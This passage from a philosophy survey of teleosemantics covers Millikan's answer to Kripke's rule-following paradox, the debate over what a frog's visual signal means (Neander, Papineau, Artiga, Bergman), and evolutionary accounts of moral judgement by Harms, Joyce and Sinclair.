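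Millikan acknowledged that she was assuming an objective difference between natural properties and artificial ones like grue, or between laws of nature and regularities that merely happen to hold. She replied that she was trying to solve Kripke's paradox, not to defend common-sense ontology. In her view, Goodman's puzzle is about how anyone can *know* which properties are basic, whereas Kripke's is about what meaning consists in.

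This division of labour is fair, since biologists rely on the same difference when they say that selection favoured hearts for pumping and not for "pumping until the year 2100". But Lewis had already used naturalness to argue that people mean plus, so why does Millikan need history at all? She needs it because only history excludes the overkill rule, "chase anything that covers half a degree", which is no more artificial than "catch females" and fits the males' behaviour better. The assumption does fit awkwardly with her view that the mapping rules of signals can be as bizarre as you like. Perhaps she could say that a bizarre rule is acceptable if selection actually worked through it, as it would have done with Shea's scrambled code, but that an exception which has never affected anything is not.

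The 1990 paper also doesn't specify the *Homo sapiens* rules. Millikan said they were probably very abstract rules for forming concepts, and left it to psychologists to find out what they are and how arithmetic lessons lead people to mean plus. We can state the rat's inborn rule and, given its illness, deduce its aversion, but nobody can yet do the same for "plus". The argument therefore shows only that if inborn rules and ordinary schooling together fix one purpose, there is a fact about what "plus" means.

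People kept asking Millikan how she knew that we don't all mean quus. She answered that if we did, "plus" would mean quus, so her statement "we all mean plus" would still be true. This addresses the worry that we might one day discover we had been quusing all along, but it doesn't show that anything in our history selects a single operation for the word to mean.

Selection also never acted on how anyone added very large numbers. In *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, Boghossian (2015) considers whether anything in nature could exclude a quus that differs from plus only at numbers too large for anyone to take in. He uses Edward Stabler's example of a plain wire that computes the identity function by passing on as many electrical pulses as it receives. If the wire burns out after 57 pulses, we would ordinarily say that it has stopped working. But if its normal operation were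 to conduct 57 pulses and then stop, it would have computed a different function perfectly. The wire itself does not determine what counts as normal operation, though its designer's intentions can. Brains have no designer, and Boghossian recognises the temptation to let biology set the standard instead. He objects, citing Millikan's paper, that evolution could hardly have been sensitive to what we would do with numbers that no creature like us can reach.

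Millikan could reply by analogy with the blind spot. A male hoverfly can't respond to an image moving at 505 degrees per second, just as a person can't respond to a number too long to read in a lifetime. In both cases, the question would be whether the limit helps to explain past successes. When someone puts 68 shells with 57 shells and expects 125, she is right because of how collections combine, which doesn't depend on the largest number she could have read. So the clause "up to the largest number anyone can read" also seems to add nothing to the explanation.

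Boghossian would not accept this, because it again assumes that addition is objectively simpler than its rivals. He sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. He argues that a solution that appeals to naturalness would have to introduce the notion to solve some other problem, such as what makes things similar, and then show that it also favours addition. The explanation about shells may be able to do that, since it concerns collections of physical things, but it would need a good deal of work.

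If Boghossian is right, the damage to Millikan's theory is limited. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan admitted that what selection or learning has selected for is often vague or indeterminate, but held that such indeterminacies are "local, not holistic". An indeterminacy about unreachable numbers would not affect any answer anyone will ever give, and 5 would still be the wrong answer to 68 + 57. Boghossian would reply that the problem extends beyond arithmetic. The word "dog" applies to all possible dogs as well as actual ones, so its meaning also has to settle infinitely many cases.

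Hlobil (2022), in *Teleo-Inferentialism*, defends an answer close to Millikan's. He identifies the content of a word or thought with the norms for reasoning with it rather than with what it stands for. These norms come from an innate capacity to learn how to reason. When that capacity works well, ordinary lessons with "+" produce a capacity to add. A pupil who starts saying 5 after the same lessons has a defective capacity for addition. A Martian in the same physical state might have a perfect capacity for quus, if healthy Martians normally learn quus from such lessons. Humans could learn quus too, but their teachers would have to tell them that numbers above 56 are special.

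Hlobil compares the problem of large numbers with reading aloud. No one could finish a book of a billion pages, yet the capacity to read aloud sets a standard for how to read it. This is plausible, but he uses evaluative descriptions from the start, such as "non-defective only if it yields a capacity for addition", and concedes that a description in other terms might not be enough. His naturalism permits this because it counts capacities as natural whether or not they can be reduced to something more basic. But Boghossian's challenge does not depend on reduction. He argues that natural facts, described without mentioning meaning or thought, do not even settle whether we mean plus. Hlobil can answer him only if facts about which capacities are defective also count as natural facts and can settle what the others leave open.

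Hlobil also accepts a consequence that shows how far these theories depart from the community view. Abby grows up on an island where her parents teach her British spelling. Because of a fault in how she learns, she always spells the American way. On his account, she has a defective capacity for British spelling, and she still has it the day she arrives in America, even though she spells every word as her new neighbours do. She acquires the capacity for American spelling only after living there for a while, perhaps without noticing any change.

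### Does a function supply an "ought"?

Kripke objected that dispositions determine what a speaker will say, not what she should say. Millikan's appeal to functions seems open to the same objection, since a male hoverfly whose blind spot makes him fail to follow his rule has done nothing he ought not to have done. If getting a sum wrong means violating an obligation, Millikan has not explained such errors.

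In *Oughts and Thoughts* (2007), Anandi Hattiangadi argued that no such obligation exists. She stated the weaker and stronger readings of Kripke's "should" more exactly. For a speaker who means green by "green", they are:

- *norm-relativity*: she applies "green" correctly to a thing if and only if it is green;
- *prescriptive normativity*: she ought to apply "green" to a thing if and only if it is green.

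Hattiangadi accepted the first and rejected the second. According to Reinaldo Elugardo's review of *Oughts and Thoughts*, she pointed out that nobody can apply "green" to every green thing, and nobody is obliged to do the impossible. Weakening the claim doesn't save it. If Matilda says "My house is on fire" when it isn't, in order to deceive someone, she may be doing something morally wrong, but she breaks no obligation that comes from the meaning of "on fire". She could not deceive anybody with the phrase unless she meant by it what it ordinarily means.

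A standard of correctness can exist without a duty to meet it. Souza Filho (2025) illustrates this in *Semantic naturalism and the normativity of meaning* with the metre bar in Paris. It is correct to call something a metre long if and only if it is the same length as the bar, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to call it that. He concludes that the normativity of meaning would threaten naturalistic theories of meaning, such as Millikan's, only if it were prescriptive, and that it is not.

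Elugardo thinks that a sceptic could still use a more careful version, on which speakers ought to see to it that they apply "green" only to green things. Ginsborg (2010), in another review of *Oughts and Thoughts*, is not persuaded, because the meaning of "green" gives nobody a reason to avoid calling other things green unless they already have a reason to speak the truth. This seems right, and it explains why the obligation looked plausible, since people nearly always have that reason.

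Philosophers on different sides of the dispute have doubted that meaning involves obligation. By 2015, Boghossian doubted that meaning was normative in the strict sense, and held that using a word incorrectly may just be applying it to something it isn't true of. Kusch, who defends Kripke, also opposes the idea that meaning is normative. According to *semantic normativity 2* (2008), a blog post on the debate, Kusch treats Kripke's remarks about normativity as part of an immanent critique, which uses an opponent's own assumptions against them. If he is right, a naturalist who never assumed that meaning is normative has nothing to answer on this point.

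Hattiangadi nevertheless held that Kripke's argument from mistakes, which does not depend on any "ought", defeats teleosemantic theories as well as dispositional ones. The argument is strongest against theories that describe conditions in which a speaker would never go wrong. Millikan's theory does not require such conditions. A healthy male hoverfly in good light will still chase a bird, and his chase is a failure because of what earlier chases achieved. To refute Millikan's theory with the argument from mistakes, one would have to show that the history of selection does not determine the function.

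A theorist can divide a speaker's answers into those that result from her disposition to add and those in which something interfered. The sceptic can grant that she has no duty to give the first kind of answer and still ask, as Ginsborg does, why those answers are the *correct* ones. Functions do better here than dispositions, because the successful turns of ancestral hoverflies explain why hoverflies have the mechanism at all and the failures do not. The two sets of turns therefore differ in more than frequency. But this is a standard for a mechanism, and some philosophers want more from a standard for thought. Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, discusses John Haugeland's argument that neither biological nor social rules can provide a foundation for telling the truth. If Haugeland is right, Millikan's view and the community view both fail.

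Hlobil, unlike Hattiangadi, still regards meaning as normative. He says that a person's grasp of addition guides her next answer as her capacity to raise her arm guides its movement. She does not first consult an obligation and then obey it. This account captures something that a list of correct answers leaves out, though a critic of normativity could accept it as a description of skill.

Millikan may need only a more modest source of obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* describes instrumental norms, which tell people how to reach a goal and apply only to those who have it. Someone who wants to know how many shells she has ought to get the sum right. Her purpose of adding makes 125 the correct answer, and her interest in the shells gives her a reason to care. If she doesn't care how many there are and says 5 to annoy her teacher, her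 answer is still wrong, but she may have done nothing she ought not to have done.

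## What a frog's visual signal means: the dispute over determinate content from 1990

A hungry frog flicks out its tongue at a passing fly, and it does the same when a small lead pellet is sent past it. On Millikan's account, a male hoverfly that chases a bird fails at what his chase is for, and it seems natural to say that the frog has also made a mistake, by taking the pellet for a fly. In *A Theory of Content* (1990), Fodor argued that a history of natural selection gives us no reason to say that the frog is mistaken.

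Suppose that in an imaginary pond every fly is a small, dark, moving thing, and nothing else is. Frogs there that snapped at flies also snapped at small, dark, moving things, and they left the same number of descendants under either description. We can therefore say that the frog's visual system has the function of detecting flies, so the signal is false when a pellet later sets it off. We can also say that its function is to detect small, dark, moving things, which makes the same signal true. If the choice is ours, the content depends on how we describe the frog, and the theory has not explained it in natural terms.

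A common reply uses a distinction the philosopher Elliott Sober drew in 1984. He described a toy in which balls of several sizes fall through sieves with smaller and smaller holes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and these happen to be green. There is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* smallness, because colour has no effect on whether a ball gets through. Similarly, two properties of flies can always occur together and still have different effects. Flies fed ancestral frogs because they were nutritious, not because they were dark.

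This is a good answer to the argument about the pond, but a second problem remains, because being small, dark and moving also had the effect of setting off the snap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neander illustrated the problem with antelopes. Suppose selection favoured a changed form of haemoglobin that took up more oxygen. This let the antelopes move to higher ground, where they found richer summer pasture, which improved their health and their chances of breeding. Selection favoured the haemoglobin for all of these effects. The frog's visual system has a similar chain of useful effects. It responded to small, dark, moving things, which helped the frog to catch them, which gave it nutrients, which helped it to survive and reproduce. The prey's appearance matters at the start of this chain and its food value at the end, and this would be true even in a pond full of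 drifting specks of dirt.

### What sets off the snap

The example comes from *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), in which Jerome Lettvin and three colleagues recorded from single fibres in a frog's optic nerve. One kind of fibre responded best to a dark object that was smaller than the patch of the scene the fibre covered and kept stopping and starting. Brightening or dimming the lights did not change its response.

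The experimenters also held a colour photograph of grass and flowers, seen from a frog's point of view, about 7 inches from the eye. The fibre did not respond when they moved the whole photograph, but it responded strongly when they used a magnet to move a fly-sized object, one degree wide (about 3 millimetres at that distance), across it. The response disappeared when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together. These results fitted the frogs' behaviour, since they would go after any small moving thing but would starve surrounded by food that kept still.

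The German zoologist Jörg-Peter Ewert did similar work on toads from the 1960s. He put a toad in a glass container, moved inedible cardboard shapes around it and counted how often it turned towards them. A narrow strip that moved lengthwise, as a worm does, made the toad turn many times. The same strip standing on end and moving sideways had little or no effect, and a large square made the toad duck or back away. The shapes that made the toad turn most often also tended to produce the strongest response in a class of midbrain cells known as T5(2).

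A frog with damage to its thalamus, which normally restrains snapping, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. A theory of content therefore has to account for three cases: a healthy frog snapping at a fly, a healthy frog snapping at a pellet, and a brain-damaged frog snapping at a looming hand. The philosophers in the dispute accept the experimental results but disagree about which part of the animal's history fixes what the signal means.

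### Frog food

Millikan's answer follows from her general theory. The consumer of the signal is the mechanism that shoots out the tongue, and its function is to provide the frog with food. The mechanism performed this function in the past because there was food where the signal indicated. The signal therefore means "there is frog food here now", and a frog that snaps at a pellet misrepresents, even if it is healthy. This also deals with Dretske's problem of distal content, which he raised with his bacterium, because food nourished frogs, rather than reflected light or an image on the retina.

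Someone might object that small, dark, moving things near frogs are usually edible, so we could explain the frogs' success equally well by saying that their signals matched such things. Millikan replies that this explains only why success was probable. On any particular occasion, a frog was fed because the thing it swallowed was food.

A more serious objection is that frogs also needed things other than food, such as oxygen and gravity. The reply about the bees' weather excludes these, since they normally hold with or without the signal, but it doesn't exclude every other condition. If a fly was infected or a crow was nearby, snapping could lead to disease or death instead of a meal. Neander argued in 1995 that Millikan's signal must then mean something like "food that is not infected, with no crow about". She raised the same objection about the hoverfly. Only fertile females who lived long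 enough to lay eggs contributed to later generations, so a male would misrepresent whenever he chased an infertile one.

Millikan replied that the frog's visual system could have the function of producing signals that match such a specific condition only if it were sensitive to something that carried information about infection and crows, and it isn't. Manolo Martínez argued that visual systems generally can detect these conditions in the sense Millikan needs. Suppose, for example, that there is a fly in front of the frog at 1 moment in 100, that 70 per cent of signals occur when a fly is there, and that 95 per cent of flies are healthy. The signal then raises the probability of a healthy fly from just under 1 per cent to 66.5 per cent, so it carries information about healthy flies in much the same way as it carries information about food.

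Millikan could require that the frog be able to tell healthy flies from infected ones. But frogs can't tell food from pellets either, so this stricter requirement would also rule out "frog food" as the signal's content. Her reply needs a standard between the two, and it is not obvious what that would be.

She might instead say that a good explanation of how frogs got fed would not mention the absence of crows, just as an explanation of how someone drove to work would not mention the absence of earthquakes. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, agrees that this removes some of the unwanted conditions. But he points out that the frogs succeeded partly because their prey was nutritious, partly because it was small enough to swallow and partly because it was close by, and it is hard to dismiss any of these causes as background.

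### Papineau's flying insect

Papineau also starts from how creatures use a representation, but he first developed his theory for creatures with beliefs and desires. In his version of the 1980s and 1990s, a desire's content is the effect that selection or learning favoured it for producing. A belief's content is, roughly, the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires behind them. If a desire for food and some belief make me go to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge, because the trip would satisfy my desire if food were there.

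Critics have pointed to desires that don't seem to fit teleosemantics. Nobody's ancestors gained anything from wanting to bury a broken iPhone under a magnolia tree, and a desire for sunny weather can't help bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a reply, though nobody has yet worked it out in detail. Basic desires and beliefs could give content to the concepts they contain, and people could then combine these concepts into new desires that have no history of their own. Beliefs raise a similar difficulty. A trip to the fridge relies on many beliefs, including one about where the fridge is, and even if all of them are true, the trip may still fail because of something the person has no belief about.

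Frogs seem to have no desires. Papineau cites research in which damage to parts of a frog's visual system removed some abilities and left others. A frog uses one channel of information to catch prey, another to avoid obstacles and a third to jump away from looming threats, and none of these systems can use the others' information. Nothing in the frog brings beliefs and desires together to make a decision. In a 2003 paper, Papineau argued that the content of the frog's signal is indeterminate, because the signal could equally well belong to a system for catching prey, for filling the stomach or for digesting nutrients.

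By 2016, he had changed his mind and credited Neander's notion of a *specific function*. A part's specific function is the most immediate effect it has the function of producing, at the level of analysis where we have not yet divided that part into components. The heart's specific function is to pump blood. It also helps to circulate oxygen, but if the lungs fail and no oxygen circulates, the heart has still performed its specific function. Similarly, the prey-catching system has performed its specific function if the frog catches a fly and then can't swallow it. We need to mention the visual signal only when we analyse the prey-catching system into components, so the signal belongs to that system. It means that there is a flying insect in a certain direction.

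Appealing to the system's specific function gives a principled reason to leave digestion and reproduction out of the signal's content, but it is less clear that it makes the content flying insects. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, asks why the specific function is to catch flying insects rather than non-poisonous flying insects, since the frog has no other system for avoiding poison. Papineau might accept that a frog that catches a poisonous fly has done what its prey-catching system is for. But then it is hard to see why a frog that catches a pellet has not, since the reason he gives for excluding specks of dirt, that catching them brings no advantage, applies to poisonous flies too.

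### Neander's small, dark, moving thing

Neander drew the opposite conclusion about the pellet. Her theory, as she stated it in 2013 and 2017, is about *response functions*. A system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something else. If selection favoured a visual system for responding to certain things by producing a certain state, that state represents those things. The frog's visual system responds to a fly's size, darkness and movement but not to its nutritional value, so selection could not have favoured the system for responding to nutritional value. The signal therefore means "there is something small, dark and moving here", and a frog that snaps at a pellet has represented it correctly.

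This also removes the overly specific contents, since the frog's eye was never sensitive to infections. But it brings back the problem of distal content. The frog responds to a fly only because it responds to light from the fly and to an image on its retina, so why doesn't the signal represent one of those? Neander's definition has a second clause to prevent this. A sensory state R represents C, and not something more proximal, if:

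1. selection favoured the sensory system for producing R in response to C; and
2. if selection also favoured the system for producing R in response to something more proximal, it did so because this was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

The frog responds to the small, dark, moving thing by responding to the image on its retina, not the other way around.

Several philosophers, including Artiga, have questioned whether the two clauses are consistent with each other. The tension is that the clause about means relies on what a response is *for*, and the frog's response to small, dark, moving things is presumably for getting food. Neander can reply that food is excluded from the start because the frog's visual system does not respond to food as such. But she then uses causal sensitivity to exclude what lies beyond the look of the fly, and purpose to exclude what lies before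 it. Schulte thinks the definition is consistent but gives the wrong content in some cases, perhaps including smell, which is one reason he makes his own proposal about constancy mechanisms.

Critics have also objected to the requirement that a state can represent only what can cause it. In 2017, E. J. Green argued that under Neander's version of this requirement, a state that seems to represent something as moving would really represent it as being first in one place and then in the next. This matters for the frog because Neander includes movement in the content of its signal. Todd Ganson added that we judge distance partly from cues that are correlated with it but not caused by it.

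One of Neander's two main reasons for preferring her answer was that a frog that snaps at a pellet is working just as it evolved to work, so it seems odd to say it has made an error. People often make errors when nothing in them is broken, but she thought this was because they learn and draw inferences, and a sound method of inference can lead to a false conclusion. A frog's response to small, dark, moving things, by contrast, is presumably innate.

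Papineau rejects the assumption behind this argument. A healthy frog's signal can fail for lack of a fly, just as healthy sperm can fail for lack of an egg. He seems to be right, whether or not the trait is innate. Neander's theory still allows misrepresentation, since a damaged frog's signal is false when a hand sets it off. It may also allow human errors, such as seeing something as red because it contrasts with the colours around it. But it makes error in healthy simple animals much rarer than most of her opponents would expect.

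Her other reason came from the science of vision. In standard theories of perception, the visual system first represents surface features, such as size and movement, and only then the deeper properties that matter for survival. A frog's signal that meant only "food" would skip the stage that vision scientists are trying to explain. In *How Frogs See the World*, Schulte proposed that philosophers should ask which contents fit the best scientific explanations of frogs' behaviour, rather than rely on intuitions about frogs. He argued that the contents Millikan assigns to the signal do not fit those explanations.

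This is a sensible test, but scientists' descriptions don't all support Neander. Researchers who study the T5(2) cells need to say which shapes the cells respond to, while those who study how toads feed will talk about recognising prey. Withrington (2024), in *Frogs recognize prey*, agrees with Neander that benefit-based theories assign contents that differ from those researchers use to explain animals' goal-directed behaviour. But Withrington proposes an alternative that considers the behaviour a signal guides as well as its causes, and concludes that frogs recognise prey.

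### Combining the candidates

If both the look of the fly and its food value explain why the system evolved, the signal could represent both. Nicholas Agar proposed in 1993 that it means "there is small, dark, moving frog food here". But it is hard to say which other properties to leave out, since the fly's not being poisonous and its helping the frogs to reproduce also explain their success. A theory that includes every such property gives the signal a single content, but one that nobody would otherwise have thought of. Artiga repeats Neander's joke that a theory on which every mental state meant "today is Tuesday" would also avoid indeterminacy, to show that avoiding it is not enough to make a theory plausible.

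Martínez suggested in 2013 looking at why these properties go together. Flies are small, winged, nutritious and not poisonous because of what flies are. Some philosophers of biology think of a natural kind as a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together, and Martínez identified the signal's content with the smallest such cluster that includes all the candidates. For the frog, this is roughly "fly". But certain patterns of light on the retina also explain the frogs' success, and nothing in his account seems to keep them out of the cluster. It is also unclear that everything an animal can represent belongs to such a cluster, since redness, for example, doesn't seem to.

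Artiga's own theory tries to keep the best of Millikan and Martínez. It has two steps:

1. List the properties that we must mention to explain, in Millikan's way, how the consumer performed its function.
2. From that list, choose the property that best explains why the others tend to occur together.

His main example is the dragonfly, which has nerve cells that fire only when a target about one or two degrees wide moves in a particular direction. When they fire, the dragonfly intercepts the target, and it catches its prey about 95 per cent of the time. If dragonflies ate only mosquitoes, the list would include being a mosquito, being small, being nutritious and having wings. Being a mosquito explains the other three properties, whereas being small explains none of the others, so the cells' firing means that there is a mosquito. The list excludes patterns of light because the consumer did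 not need them.

In fact, dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects. Being a mosquito does not explain the presence of an aphid, so the theory gives a disjunctive content, such as "a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper", which Artiga thinks we can report fairly well as "a bug". The same presumably goes for frogs, which don't live on flies alone. This result is reasonable, but it brings a disjunction back into a theory designed to deliver a single content.

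Artiga also argues that the contents he assigns explain behaviour. On his account, toads snap at pellets and bits of cardboard because they falsely represent that there is a fly. But the more informative explanation seems to be that their eyes and brains respond to things of that shape and movement, which is the content Neander assigns. "Fly" better explains why toads have such a response at all.

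The table shows what each view implies about the three cases.

| View | What the signal means | A fly | A pellet | A looming hand, with a damaged frog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Frog food | True | False | False |
| Papineau | A flying insect | True | False | False |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | True | True | False |
| Agar | Small, dark, moving frog food | True | False | False |
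| Martínez | A fly | True | False | False |
| Artiga | A fly, or one of a list of insects | True | False | False |
| Dennett and Bergman | No single one of these | True | True on some candidates, false on others | False |

The views disagree only about the pellet. To separate Millikan's view from Agar's, we would need a case such as a large, pale, edible moth. The signal would then be true on Millikan's view and false on Agar's.

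### The kimu

Paul Pietroski invented a case in 1992 to show that theories like Millikan's go wrong about what animals perceive. Creatures called kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives one of them a brain state, B, that occurs in response to red. Kimu with this mutation enjoy being in B, so they climb the nearest hill each morning to see the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the kimu on the hill escape, and the mutation spreads for this reason alone.

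Pietroski thought it was obvious that B means "red". But B helped the kimu only when it led them away from snorf, so on Millikan's theory it means something like "no snorf this way". Pietroski pointed out that if you plant a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu will walk towards it. They might never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one. On Neander's theory, B means "red", so a kimu that walks towards the flag has seen correctly, even though the snorf will eat it.

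Millikan accepted the consequence, arguing that the property a state represents need not be the property that causes it. A tortoise can't see that something is nutritious, so she asked how it could think "chow this way" unless some other property caused the thought. Carolyn Price, who defends a similar theory, added that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. But wanting to see something red is surely reason enough, since people get up early just to watch the sunrise.

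Papineau's reply is more persuasive. He thinks readers add to the story by imagining that the kimu have general-purpose colour vision, which could also help them find apples or avoid blood. If B guided many kinds of behaviour, they might well all succeed because something was red, and his own theory would then give B that content. If B only makes kimu climb hills, it is much less odd to say that it represents safety. This also helps explain why the frog's signal is so hard to interpret. The frog uses it for only one thing, so its behaviour gives us little evidence about whether the signal represents the prey's look or its value.

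### Accepting some indeterminacy

The dispute has lasted more than thirty years. Millikan returned to the example in *Teleosemantics and the Frogs* (2024), forty years after her first book. Philosophers disagree about both which theory gives the frog's signal the right content and what the right content would be, so they have no agreed result to test their theories against. Bergman thinks the best explanation for this lack of agreement is that the signal's content is indeterminate. Dennett had said something similar about the drinks machine in Panama, and in 1995 he also held that indeterminacy in such cases does no harm.

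Philosophers who disagree about what the frog's signal means agree about what its eye responds to, what the frog does next and how this helped its ancestors. It is hard to say what further fact could settle the matter, so their disagreement may be some evidence that the signal has no determinate content. Disagreement among philosophers is usually weak evidence that a question has no answer, since they also disagree about questions that surely have one.

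Bergman also describes a trade-off, taken from Martínez, between two things we might want from a content. Suppose, with invented figures, that a frog produces its signal 100 times. Edible prey is there 70 times, an inedible speck 28 times, and nothing the other 2 times, when the signal misfires. Suppose also that the frog gains 10 units of benefit from each meal and loses 1 with each snap.

- If the signal means "something small, dark and moving", it is true 98 times, and a true signal is worth about 6.1 units on average.
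- If the signal means "frog food", it is true only 70 times, but a true signal is worth 9 units.

The signal is more reliable if it has the content Neander assigns it, but a true signal is more useful to the frog if Millikan is right about the content. Selection depended on both reliability and usefulness, and the history of frogs doesn't determine which content to prefer.

Accepting this would not make the signal mean anything at all. No pellet ever helped a frog's ancestors, so "pellet" is not a candidate. The looming hand makes the signal false on every candidate, so frogs can still misrepresent. Of the three cases, only the pellet leaves no answer about whether the signal is false. If Bergman is right, a frog that snaps at the pellet has neither clearly made a mistake nor clearly followed a different rule correctly.

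In 2021, Bergman compared this indeterminacy with vagueness. There may be no fact about whether a man with a little hair is bald, but nobody concludes that "bald" is meaningless. *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman 2024) concludes that the two are probably different phenomena. He now defends indeterminacy by applying the usual tests for a theory of content, which are whether it accounts for the contents that people ascribe and whether it lets content serve its theoretical purposes. Those purposes include setting a standard that a state can fail to meet, making sense of the resulting behaviour, and carrying information about the world. He argues that a theory can meet both tests even if it gives some states several candidate contents. Such a theory may do better on the first test, since it can explain why careful people ascribe different contents to the same frog's signal.

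Artiga objects that many states inside human brains would also have indeterminate contents, though cognitive scientists seem to treat those contents as definite. A bigger worry is that human beliefs would be indeterminate too. If there is no fact about whether a frog has mistaken a pellet for food, there may be none about whether Joan has mistaken a fox for a cat.

Bergman answers that people use their beliefs in inference and frogs don't. Someone who sees a dark speck moving on her plate can believe that it is small and dark and wonder whether it is food. If she finds that it is a pellet, she stops thinking it might be food but still believes it is small and dark. Believing that something is food and believing that it is small and dark lead her to different conclusions and actions, so the two beliefs can have different histories of success, whereas the frog has one signal with one use. This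 plausibly explains how a person's thoughts about food come to differ from her thoughts about small, dark things. It may not explain how she comes to mean "plus", because the woman who has never added a number as large as 57 has made all her inferences with smaller numbers, and those inferences also fit quus.

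## Moral words and the error of a whole community: debates from 2000

It is fairly easy to accept that there may be no answer to whether a frog has made a mistake about a pellet, because little depends on it. It is harder to accept that there may be no answer to whether people have misapplied the word "wrong". Whole societies have approved of slavery, and most people now want to say that those societies were mistaken, not that they correctly applied a different rule. A community that agrees cannot easily be mistaken if its shared responses set the standard for its moral words. If a history of selection sets the standard instead, everyone can be mistaken at once, but perhaps by a standard that none of them would endorse.

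### Harms on signals that a rule has failed

In *The Evolution of Normative Systems*, Harms (1999) observed that philosophers who want to fit morality into the scientific picture of the world have usually recognised only two kinds of rule, laws of nature and the rules of a culture. Moral rules are not laws of nature, because nobody can break those. People can break the rules of their culture, but it is hard to see how a culture could be wrong about them. Harms added the rules of adapted design, which describe what a trait did that led selection to keep it, and the conditions in which it did so. People can break these rules, but no culture can change them by agreement, because they depend on the past.

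He used the rules to explain how moral feelings could be true or false. He did not think that anyone ought to use their traits as evolution designed them. He began with vervet monkeys, which run up the nearest tree when they hear the call for a leopard. Following Millikan, he held that the call is true in the circumstances that have made running up a tree advantageous, namely when a leopard is dangerously close.

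Other signals concern the working of another mechanism. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that humans evolved warm feelings that led them to help one another, that cheats could then exploit the helpers, and that anger at cheats evolved as a protection. Suppose the rule of cooperation is "if someone has helped you, help them in return". The function of the signal that makes people angry is to correct departures from this rule, so the signal is true when someone has received help and gives none back. If "that's wrong" puts this signal into words, the remark is true or false regardless of how many people agree with it.

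Customs that differ between cultures also fit this picture. Which side of the road people drive on is arbitrary, but someone who drives on the wrong side endangers others and breaks a convention. If humans have one mechanism that evolved to limit danger and another that evolved to enforce conventions, both produce true signals in this case. There might also be a mechanism for judging how well a custom serves the system it regulates, in which case a whole culture could be wrong to approve of a custom.

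Harms published a version of this argument as "Adaptation and Moral Realism" in 2000. He concluded that if morality is a product of natural selection, then *moral realism* follows, the view that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks about them. His realism is weaker than many realists want, because humans share the rules of design only as far as they share ancestors. Intelligent creatures descended from spiders might have different moral facts.

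### Joyce on useful falsehoods

Joyce (2001) replied in *Moral realism and teleosemantics* that the conclusion does not follow even if morality is a product of selection and teleosemantics is true, because uttering falsehoods or commands can also increase fitness. A command such as "Don't steal" could help a group as much as any true statement, even though it is neither true nor false.

Falsehoods are harder to explain, because on Millikan's theory a simple signal cannot have been false on all the occasions when it helped in the usual way. But people also have compound ideas, which get their content from simpler ones. No unicorn ever helped anyone, but the idea of a unicorn gets its content from ideas such as having four legs and having a horn. "Wrong" might be a compound idea too, which includes the idea of a demand that binds people whatever they want. Philosophers call the view that there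 are no such demands, and so nothing is wrong, an *error theory*. Even if this view is true, believing that theft is wrong may still stop people from stealing.

Harms could answer that moral feelings resemble alarm calls more than they resemble the idea of a unicorn. That may be true of a flash of anger at a cheat, but it is less plausible for a considered judgement such as "slavery is wrong", which people argue about and connect with many other beliefs. Joyce's reply therefore seems to succeed against the claim that realism *follows*, though it does not show that the error theory is true.

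### Sinclair on coordination

*Descriptivists* think the judgement that murder is wrong represents the world as being a certain moral way. *Expressivists* think the distinctively moral part of the judgement is directive, so the judgement is more like a shopping list than an inventory. Sinclair (2012), in *Metaethics, Teleosemantics and the Function of Moral Judgements*, tried to decide between these views by asking what moral judgements are for.

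He answered that they enable people to coordinate for mutual benefit. Suppose the members of a group can groom each other for ten minutes a day or for two hours. Ten minutes leaves them more able to escape predators, while two hours removes more parasites. Everyone does better under either arrangement than with no grooming, but individuals differ over which they prefer. Creatures that can discuss what is right can settle such questions without fighting. A judgement that something is wrong therefore has the function of getting everybody to avoid doing it, to disapprove of it, and to disapprove of anyone who doesn't disapprove of it.

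Allan Gibbard, an American expressivist, had written in 1990 that he could find no kind of fact that moral judgements would have needed to match in order to coordinate our ancestors. Sinclair thought this premature. He imagined a group that agrees to condemn whatever sexual practices a woman called Anna condemns. Anna turns out to condemn all sex, so the group is perfectly coordinated, but its members are frustrated and its population falls sharply. Sinclair concluded that their judgements have failed, because the function of such judgements is to coordinate people *in ways that benefit them*, which requires some sensitivity to what is beneficial. On his account, "X is wrong" both describes and directs, like the hen's food call. Its descriptive content is roughly "X is part of a pattern of action that is bad for all of us", so everyone in Anna's group is mistaken in judging all sex wrong.

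Sinclair denied that this favours descriptivism, though it seems to. Someone can accept that murder is part of a mutually harmful pattern and still ask, without confusion, whether it is wrong, so the description is not what "wrong" means. A descriptivist might try to build the moral content out of simpler contents, as with the unicorn, but Sinclair saw a difficulty whether those contents are descriptions or directives. Descriptions such as "painful" or "deadly" do not by themselves recommend or forbid anything. Directives do, but it is unclear how combining them could produce a description. He called these challenges rather than refutations, and concluded that we should lean towards expressivism.

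Others have started from a similar function but leaned towards the opposite view. *Proper Function and Ethical Judgment* (2023) also treats ethical claims as both descriptive and directive, but takes them to track the morally salient features of social situations. Johnson's *A Hybrid Illocutionary Act Theory of Ethical Thought and Discourse* combines this proposal with a defence of objective moral knowledge. It seems that the function of moral judgement cannot settle the dispute until we decide whether facts about cooperation can *be* moral facts.

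### Artiga on usefulness and truth

In 2006 Sharon Street argued that evolution is a problem for moral realists. People who believed they had special duties to their children looked after them better and left more descendants. This explains why the belief is common, whether or not people really have such duties. If the truth of our moral beliefs has nothing to do with why we hold them, we seem to have no reason to trust them.

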